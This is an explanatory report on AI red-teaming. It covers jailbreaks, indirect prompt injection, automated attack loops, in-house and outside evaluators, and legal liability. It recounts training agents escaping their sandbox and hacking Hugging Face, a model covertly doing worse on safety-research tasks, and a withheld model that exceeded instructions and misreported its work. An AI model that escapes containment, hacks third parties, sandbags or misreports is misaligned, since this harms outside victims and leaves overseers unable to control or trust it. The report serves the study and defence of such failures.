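# Who Should Red-Team AI Systems, What Would Make Them Do It, and How Findings Can Be Shared Safely

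## What is an AI red-team exercise, and why is it unclear who should run one?

An AI red-team exercise is an authorised attempt to make an AI system fail by acting as an attacker would. Its purpose is to find and fix the system's weaknesses before a real attacker can exploit them. Developers, the companies that train AI models and decide on their release, run these exercises on new models, sometimes for months before release. Businesses that build products on those models, government institutes, universities and members of the public run red-team exercises too.

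The term "red team" comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams". Computer security later adopted it for teams that try to break into a network the way an intruder would. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) recommended exploring the practice for AI and asked who should be responsible for it. There is still no agreed answer, and even a fairly ordinary exercise shows some of the difficulty.

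### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose an online furniture shop wants a chat assistant on its website. The assistant runs on a language model that the shop rents from a developer. It can look up orders, read customers' emails and approve refunds of up to £200. Before launch, the shop hires a small red team.

The shop and the team start by choosing a threat. Security specialists call the result a threat model, which describes the system, its weak points, the people who might exploit them and the harm that could follow. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, treats this as the choice on which all the others depend, since it determines which tests are allowed and what counts as a harmful output. CSET compares it to a bank testing its vault. A bank that fears cat burglars gives its testers lockpicks and rope, while one that fears a smooth talker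 gives them personnel files. Testers equipped for one job may well miss the other weakness. The furniture shop chooses a fraudster with an ordinary customer account who wants refunds for goods that nobody bought. The exercise will therefore teach it little about a thief who is after home addresses, or an honest customer who gets wrong advice about a warranty.

The next stage is agreeing on rules. In computer security, testers and their host set written "rules of engagement" before any attack begins. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), these cover the scope of the work, red lines to prevent accidental damage, the timetable for disclosing and repairing flaws, and legal protection for testers who act in good faith. The furniture shop's team agrees to test a copy of the assistant loaded with invented customer data, to stop if it reaches a real account,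 and to publish nothing for three months. AI teams often neglect this stage. Sinha and colleagues checked 99 papers on AI red-teaming for each stage of an exercise and found none that reported this kind of preparation.

The testers then attack the assistant by talking to it, noticing what it refuses, rephrasing, and trying again over longer conversations. They also plant instructions in the emails it reads to see whether it will follow a stranger's commands, an attack called "indirect prompt injection". Much of this work is repetitive, and another AI model can generate variations faster than a person can type them.

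A red-team exercise needs a way to judge its results. A simple program can check whether a refund went through, but it is harder to decide whether a reply was misleading or abusive, and many teams give that job to a language model. CSET examined 18 tools for running such tests. Over half had an AI judge, none explicitly provided for human scoring, and their documentation did not discuss how reliable the scores were. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that used both a program and a language model to judge most of its test scenarios. The program checked whether the AI agent had carried out the harmful action. The language model then scored the agent's last message from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack from the user, and an attack had to score above 7 on each criterion to count.

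The team gives the shop a report of its findings. Each finding describes a flaw, how the testers reached it, what happened as a result and how serious it is. A flaw is a condition or behaviour that lets the system break a stated or implied policy on safety or security. For example, one finding might be that the shop's assistant refunded an order that did not exist in 6 of 200 attempts.

The shop can now lower the refund limit, require a human to approve each payment, or add a filter for suspicious requests. Only the developer can change the model itself. After the repair, the team repeats its old attacks, tries new variants, and checks that honest customers still get their refunds. The exercise now concerns at least four parties: the shop, the testers, the developer, and every other business that rents the same model and doesn't know about the problem.

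### Safeguards and jailbreaks

When developers test their own models, they spend much of their effort on safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are trained into the model, making it likely to refuse certain requests. Others sit outside the model, such as a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

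A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The attacker may only write messages, without breaking into a computer or changing any code. The model could already produce the output, and the safeguard only made it hard to get. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new one for each question.

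### Why people use the word so loosely

Several other kinds of test resemble red-teaming. Penetration testers look for ways into a computer system, whereas a red team models a particular adversary and maps the weaknesses that adversary would see. A benchmark uses the same questions for every model, which makes scores easy to compare but leaves no room to adapt an attack to the model's last answer. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources defines an AI audit as an evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a normative framework (a set of rules), but a red team may find a serious flaw that no rule covers. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, so nobody selects a team.

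In practice, these boundaries are unclear. In December 2024, CSET brought together people from universities, government and industry to discuss AI testing. CSET (2025) reported that participants generally agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods, though some disagreed, and that there were no best practices for carrying it out. Participants found it especially hard to separate red-teaming from tests of what a model can do. Practitioners interviewed in *Organization Matters* (2025) also described the work differently. Testers at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks aimed at technical risks, a risk manager described something closer to content moderation done in advance, and another interviewee's team worked from a fixed list of keywords.

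The meaning of "red-teaming" has also broadened because the work has. Microsoft's red team began with traditional security flaws and attacks on older machine-learning models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how its scope widened when models gained new abilities and access to outside tools. There is also disagreement about aims. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) infers from existing practice that AI red teams mainly seek coverage, a view of every harm a system might do. Sinha and colleagues want them to concentrate on the weaknesses a realistic attacker is most likely to exploit, and a team with a fixed budget can't fully do both.

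In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six publicly reported exercises and surveyed 104 research papers. The exercises had little in common beyond the name. Some testers were specialists who worked over six or seven months before a release, while crowdworkers and visitors to a live event had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task. Only half of the reports gave specific examples of the harmful behaviour found. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues ask whether red-teaming is concrete enough for a regulator to base a requirement on, or merely "the stuff of vibes". They argue that offering it as the answer to every worry verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much.

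That charge needs some qualification, because Feffer and colleagues worked from public documents and acknowledge that companies may do more in private. They also found that, in every case, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Their complaint is therefore mostly about what companies and governments claim on the basis of an exercise. As CSET points out, an exercise can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. When a developer promises to red-team a model "for safety", people tend to hear a guarantee, but the exercise will only show how the model behaved under certain conditions.

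Standards bodies may yet produce a shared definition. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists an international specification on AI red-teaming, registered in April 2025, whose scope includes definitions and terminology. In August 2026, DIN, its German counterpart, still listed it as a project.

For now, whoever runs a red-team exercise also decides much of what its results mean. Those decisions include what to test, who tests it and how to define success (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, *Red Teaming AI*, 2024). A rival company's engineers, an academic laboratory and a group of patient advocates would each find different faults in a medical chatbot. People also disagree about what counts as success. Of the papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 dealt only with risks that reasonable people dispute, such as hate speech, whose definition is contested, and 19 only with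 risks that everyone would call a failure, such as leaking private data. A company that makes all of these choices itself and publishes none of them can in effect certify its own product.

Feffer and colleagues observe that an internal red team may never recommend blocking a release, because it has a conflict of interest, while an external team may be more willing to recommend it but often has no power to enforce it. They suggest mixed teams, with some mechanism that forces the company to disclose what the team recommended and how the company responded.

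### How flaws in AI models differ from software bugs

Computer security has decades of experience finding, reporting and repairing flaws. Much of that experience applies to AI, but three differences limit how much.

Changing a line of code rarely fixes a flaw in an AI model. A programmer who finds a bug in a shop's payment page can usually locate the mistake and correct it, but Sinha and colleagues note that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have worked for over a decade on adversarial examples, images altered so that a classifier misreads them, and have made little progress. A developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but both may make the model worse in other ways. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which models with overzealous safety training refused to explain how to buy a can of coke. Conventional computing has some similar problems. Sinha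 and colleagues point to Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that engineers consider unpatchable in general. The industry blocks the known attacks and adds layers of defence to make new ones harder to carry out, and Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI.

Success is also probabilistic, so the same attack on the same model may fail nine times and work on the tenth. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred attempts, so a success rate that looks negligible in a report may not stop an attacker who keeps trying.

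VentureBeat reported prompt injection results that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, so some of the test situations must have been far more resistant than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts, the setting and the safeguards in force.

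Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because by a common rule of thumb, no failures in 129 independent trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of a little over 2%, and a real attacker would not pick scenarios at random.

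Finally, an attack that works on one company's model may also work on its rivals' models. Dziemian and colleagues collected about 272,000 attempts by 464 contest participants against 13 models from several companies. Every model failed, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several model families. These results probably overstate how easily attacks transfer between models, since participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. Also, 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, failed on every closed model. But vulnerabilities shared between companies also occur outside contests. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method of extracting a model's training data. OpenAI patched its system, but Google later released models with the same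 vulnerability.

### The questions of 2018

Brundage and colleagues wrote before most of this evidence existed. Their report grew out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, chaired it. Participants came from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several universities. They discussed threats and possible defences on the first day, and the next day a smaller group voted on which measures seemed useful and tractable.

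The report, published a year later by 26 authors, ends with an appendix of questions for further research. In the entry on red-teaming, the authors ask what the history of such exercises teaches, and whether they can detect most serious vulnerabilities or whether there are too many places to attack. They ask who should be responsible for conducting the exercises, and how those people "could be incentivised to do so". Other questions concern the skills an attacker needs, ways to get lessons adopted, and extending red-teaming to physical and political threats. The authors also ask how to share lessons with other organisations that may be open to similar attacks without disclosing the methods to bad actors. Elsewhere in the appendix, they ask what the equivalent of "patching" is for an AI system, and whether governments or charities might pay bounties where vendors will not.

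At the time, they wrote, systematic stress-testing of real-world AI systems "has only just begun". There is now a great deal of it, but it is still hard to decide who should be responsible for it and how to share the findings, because a model's developer has the best access to it but also the most to lose from bad news about it, and the detail that helps another defender repair a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it.

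## What can a developer's own red team do, and does the company act on its findings?

A developer's own staff can test a model before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Some models never leave the company. In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, and one of the most capable was a research prototype it never planned to release. Nobody else could have tested that prototype beforehand unless OpenAI had taken in an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Early testing also leaves the company more choices, since it can still change the training or keep the model away from its own staff. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as its developer intends) for GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, that can block even internal use.

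In-house testers can also work on a model without its safeguards. An outsider who asks a finished product for help with a cyberattack and is refused learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not what the model could have done without them. The developer needs to know both, because a weak filter may be good enough for a model that can do little harm but not for a very capable one. OpenAI (2026) said it switched off its production filters in tests of hacking ability because those tests aim to estimate the most that a model can do.

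Members of an internal red team also know how their colleagues trained the model and which filters surround it, and they can read the logs to see why an attack got through. They can discuss a dangerous flaw with the engineers who will fix it, without sending the details outside the company. They can also immediately run all their old attacks against each new version.

### The teams at Microsoft and Google

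Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, including models, plugins and finished applications. According to Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, the team starts with the harm a system could do in actual use and works back to the weaknesses that would allow it. They also report that attackers often succeed with simple methods and don't need sophisticated mathematics. One video-processing application was vulnerable because it contained an outdated software component, a flaw that a conventional security tester would recognise but a test of the language model alone would miss. For Phi-3, a family of small language models, Microsoft used what it calls a "break-fix" cycle, in which the red team attacked the models and engineers repaired them over several rounds.

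Google described its AI red team in July 2023. The team included machine learning specialists and sat close to the company's existing security red team, which already simulated attacks by hostile states, criminals and malicious insiders. Google found that conventional security controls reduced the risk considerably, but that some findings had no simple fix. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, describes a more continuous approach, in which an automated system attacks past, current and future versions of the Gemini models and adapts its attacks to the defences it meets. Some defences that looked strong against a fixed set of attacks did much worse against adaptive ones, which is a good argument for a standing team over a single exercise before launch.

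These accounts come from the companies themselves. They describe how the teams find flaws, but not what share of the findings product groups fixed.

### What automation can do, and what it leaves for people

Automated red-teaming usually involves three models. An attacker model writes a message meant to provoke a particular kind of harm, the target model replies, and a judge model scores how close the reply came to that harm. The attacker uses the reply and the score to write another attempt, and the loop runs until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. Testers keep the successful attacks to try on later versions, and engineers can use them as training data.

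In an early demonstration of automated red teaming, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to pick out offensive replies. The method found tens of thousands, far more than a small team could have found by hand. But when the researchers rewarded the question-writing model heavily for success, it tended to repeat itself. One version mostly asked variations on what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A large number of successful attacks may therefore reflect only a few distinct flaws.

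People still have to decide which harms matter, supply the first examples in an unfamiliar field, and check the judge. Microsoft's team found that it needed specialists for subjects such as medicine, people who knew the language and culture in question, and human testers to assess how a chatbot treats a user in distress. *Organization Matters* reports the views of 15 red teamers on automated tools. Eleven had high hopes for such tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Models have improved a great deal since those interviews, so the complaint about accuracy may be out of date. One tester, who was short of convincing misinformation to test with, was already using ChatGPT to rewrite each example into many variants, and his whole team adopted the method.

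Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that much of what is now called red-teaming is structured testing that companies could automate. They say a red team should also question the assumptions behind a system, including whether the problem needs AI at all. They would involve the team in seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement, and staff it with legal and management people as well as engineers. This is a much larger job than attacking a finished model, and companies seem unlikely to hand it to an automated loop.

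Another, newer risk of delegating red-teaming to a model is that the model may covertly underperform. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, against about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, and did not disclose that it was doing worse work. A developer that delegates red-teaming to such a model can't treat a lack of findings as evidence of safety unless it also checks that the model is really looking for flaws, for example by planting some on purpose.

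### Why a company may not want to know

The company that pays a red team also has to deal with the consequences of what the team finds. If the team finds a serious flaw a week before launch, the company may have to retrain the model, miss the launch date and disappoint investors. If the company fixes the flaw, the harm never happens, so nobody can show how much money the fix saved.

*Organization Matters* interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, including company employees, contractors, university researchers and a product manager. The study recruited them through professional networks and personal referrals, and the main interviews averaged 46 minutes. It coded the transcripts for recurring themes and identified three patterns, which it calls resistance, mediocrity and inertia.

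Companies resist red-teaming largely because it happens late. Eleven interviewees said it began after the software had been built, and four said it happened just before public release. By then every serious finding threatens the schedule. One contractor recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the testers should let the defenders (the blue team) win. Another tester's team interrupted the sensors used by an AI weather-prediction system. The defenders could not fix the weakness, and the company's furious leaders ordered the attacks to stop.

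The researchers use "mediocrity" to mean aiming for the minimum that regulators require. An expert who tested a government chatbot worked from an official list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot reproduce them. Such a test could easily miss a harm that involved none of those terms. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators were unlikely to single out any but the worst offender.

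In-house testers have the advantage of knowing how their colleagues trained a model, but they tend to look for faults where those colleagues have already looked. Outside expertise doesn't always help. Psychologists who advised on a therapy chatbot knew their field but not how people behave with a chatbot, and users found the standard psychological questionnaires confusing or too long.

Many of the testers also had little standing. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to staff who had to look at disturbing material. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Interns and junior staff, especially those struggling with the work, are badly placed to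 tell a product director to delay a launch.

Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is. More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience, and the researchers mostly did not hear from the managers the testers criticised. Conditions at Microsoft or OpenAI may be quite different. But the pressure that late testing creates doesn't depend on anything specific to China, and a larger budget would not remove it.

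### What turns a finding into a fix

Majumdar and colleagues argue that a company must track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused new problems. Without these steps, they write, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". They think a company can reasonably leave a finding unfixed if the risk is small and somebody has actually decided to accept it.

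The furniture shop's assistant refunded a non-existent order in 6 of 200 attempts. This finding first needs a named owner, because otherwise the shop may wait for the developer to retrain the model while the developer waits for the shop to lower its refund limit. The owner needs a priority based on the likely loss and how easily a fraudster could repeat the attack. The repair should also have a deadline, with a temporary measure such as human approval of refunds until it is ready.

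The retest needs more attempts than people might expect. Six successes in 200 attempts is a rate of 3%. If the repair did nothing and each attempt is independent, the chance that 50 new attempts all fail is 0.97^50, or about 22%, and the shop could easily mistake that result for a successful repair. It would need roughly 100 failed attempts in a row to bring the chance below 5%. It should also try new variants, since a filter may block only the old wording.

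Finally, somebody must be able to delay the release when the owner misses the deadline or the retest fails. The arrangement is weak if that person's bonus depends on the launch date. A company can give this power to a safety committee or a senior executive outside the product group, but it has to do so before the red team reports a finding, when nobody yet knows which product would be affected.

### A warning that reached the wrong people

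OpenAI had a warning of this kind in spring 2026 and did not act on it in time. During training runs in May and June, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had not allowed either in many of the training environments. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first message appeared on 12 May, and an internal team noticed both behaviours late that month. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders in charge of the response did not know how significant the messages were. Their staff repaired the affected service, and tests of hacking ability resumed.

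Those tests contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards and was not running the monitors it uses elsewhere to read a model's reasoning. Some agents that could not solve their tasks looked for the answers outside the test. They escaped the isolated environment and, from 11 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion involved roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, according to the legal alert *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events a day later.

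For about six weeks, OpenAI had relevant evidence, but nobody there both understood it and had the authority to stop the tests. The company has acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It is now writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the company had improved its monitors with the incident in mind.

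The response took time as well as staff effort. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and did not restart one large run until 28 August.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Test results then changed OpenAI's plans at least twice in two months. After internal evaluations in August, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, its term for the highest level of concern. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI then expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It released the model in September with stronger protections.

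Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Tests had shown that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then inaccurately describe what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI had planned the release for October. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

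This is evidence that a developer can hold back a model because of its own tests, which Feffer and colleagues had not found in any of their six exercises. But the circumstances made the decision easier. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to hold it back. The company had also launched three other models that month, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026). It was also under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach. The decision would be harder for a company with nothing else to sell, if the flaw endangered outsiders but customers would never notice it.

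### Who answers for damage done by a test?

The owner of a system can authorise a red-team exercise on it, but Hugging Face had not authorised one. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had also entered the systems of three outside organisations without authorisation. Two of the three had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that had left some test environments connected to the internet.

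The law on this is unsettled. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes a piece by the law professor Gabriel Weil, who argued that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, the company would be liable. Weil added that, for now, the law treats an AI agent very differently.

Criminal liability in the United States would depend on what the company knew and intended. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, covers anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could plausibly call it reckless to switch off a capable model's safeguards while its test environment still has a link to the outside world. They cite the 1991 case of *United States v. Morris*, in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying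 program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. The comparison is imperfect because Morris designed his program to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI meant its models to stay inside the test. Recklessness is the standard only for the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to show that the access was intentional. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed.

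A civil claim looks more promising, though the standard is disputed. Under negligence, a court would ask whether the developer took reasonable care and could have foreseen the escape. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the damage however careful it had been. Strict liability would give developers a stronger reason to invest in containment, and the victim would not have to prove what went wrong inside the developer's laboratory. It would also make dangerous tests more expensive, so a company might run fewer of them and know less about its models. Negligence avoids some of that problem, and it will probably become easier to prove because, as Calo pointed out, the next developer whose test escapes can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

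Hugging Face has not tested any of these theories. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company would not take legal action at that time. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and the full records of what the agents had done, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The victim of a test may therefore not learn exactly what happened unless the tester shares its logs.

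On 29 September a public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face hack. According to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the group alleges that about 700 agents took part in the hack and that OpenAI is responsible for their conduct. The complaint focuses on OpenAI's choices as a tester, including disabling safeguards and giving the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to computers. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a California law signed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI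 says the suit has no merit.

Moving such tests outside the company would not remove the danger. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a security firm that tests its models, also ran an evaluation in which a misconfiguration let the models reach the public internet. With two companies involved, it would be even less clear who should pay for any damage. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record, before any test with reduced safeguards, what risks they considered, what containment they relied on and who approved the decision, because such a record can help rebut a charge of recklessness. Everyone involved could also learn from it, before the test begins, who is responsible for stopping the test.

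## When should outsiders test, and who controls what they see and say?

Outside evaluators, organisations that test a developer's models but are independent of it, can find weaknesses that a capable internal team has missed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, lists two examples from 2026 in its *Updates*, both involving systems that the developer's staff had known for longer than the outside testers had. In March it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another research group, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new vulnerabilities.

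Outsiders also have skills that not every developer has on staff. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside tests of GPT-5 that covered, among other things, hacking, deception and planning biology lab work, and few people are expert in more than one of these.

Outsiders can also make a result more believable, because a company that declares its own model safe has an interest in the answer. The company can't settle the matter by publishing everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It proposes that independent experts examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. The lead author, Miles Brundage, also co-chaired the 2017 workshop behind the original questions about red-teaming. Several of the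 other authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have more work if companies took the advice.

### Testing before release is often too late

Outsiders have usually tested models shortly before release. Before releasing its o3 model in 2025, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) as well as the versions it was preparing to launch, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). The testers included METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and two government institutes. Testers can have very little time. Apollo Research and the British government's institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

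Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or work against their developers, thinks testing the final version is too late for the most serious risks. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before its public release. Much also depends on things that a test of the model can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms. Models have also become better at recognising tests, and may behave better when they know they are being tested.

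Rare behaviour is another reason for evaluators to look at more than the finished product. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 long tasks. An evaluator with time to run 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If the evaluator can search the developer's records of a million tasks, a good search should find around 100 cases.

A short test before release makes sense for a new filter or refusal training, because the public will encounter those safeguards. For a minor update, Charnock and colleagues think access to the model's answers alone may be enough. Outsiders need to start testing earlier and continue longer when the concern is what a model does during training or inside the company.

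### Four ways to keep control of an outside test

A developer can invite outside testers and still influence what they find. Suppose the furniture shop wants a clean report on its refund assistant. It could choose a firm known for lenient reports and hint at another contract next year. It could give the testers access to the chat window but not to the emails the assistant reads, and it could reserve the right to approve their report. The shop's customers would then learn very little from the report, even if the testers were honest.

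A developer can influence outside testers through selection, payment, access and control over publication. These are hard to separate in practice. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, which amount to free use of their models. An evaluator that takes no money may still worry about losing access to the next model.

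METR's record also shows that outside testing often depends on a developer's invitation. METR lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can decide whether outsiders see it before release.

### The arrangements of late 2026

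In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. The results differ considerably.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company started with METR in its effort to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

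OpenAI named four embedded assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each with a narrower job:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls, and whether anyone would be able to detect it.
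- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the agreements.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
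- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Transluce agrees about its own part, saying its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That seems fair, since Goodfire's findings go mainly to the people whose training runs it examines.

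| Arrangement | Selection and payment | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no payment | Internal tools at about the level of Anthropic's own risk staff; open conversation with employees | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI chose Apollo Research | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems; approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
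| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves each person; no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected internal tests and past transcripts | Transluce writes the report; OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI chose METR, which takes no payment | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run; METR sets its own priorities within it | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request a delay |
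| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI chose Goodfire | Model internals | Goodfire will publish lessons as the work goes on, under the same OpenAI rules |
| Ordinary test before release | The developer invites the tester | Usually the model's answers, for days or weeks | Depends on the contract, often with an NDA |

The ordinary test can be better than the last row suggests. OpenAI gave METR GPT-5's full reasoning and background information, which made METR more confident than usual in its conclusions, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed the report.

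### Who may cut or delay a report

Three sets of terms have governed METR's recent work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under the oldest, which let Anthropic veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions, even though the review was critical. METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do worse, and it judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

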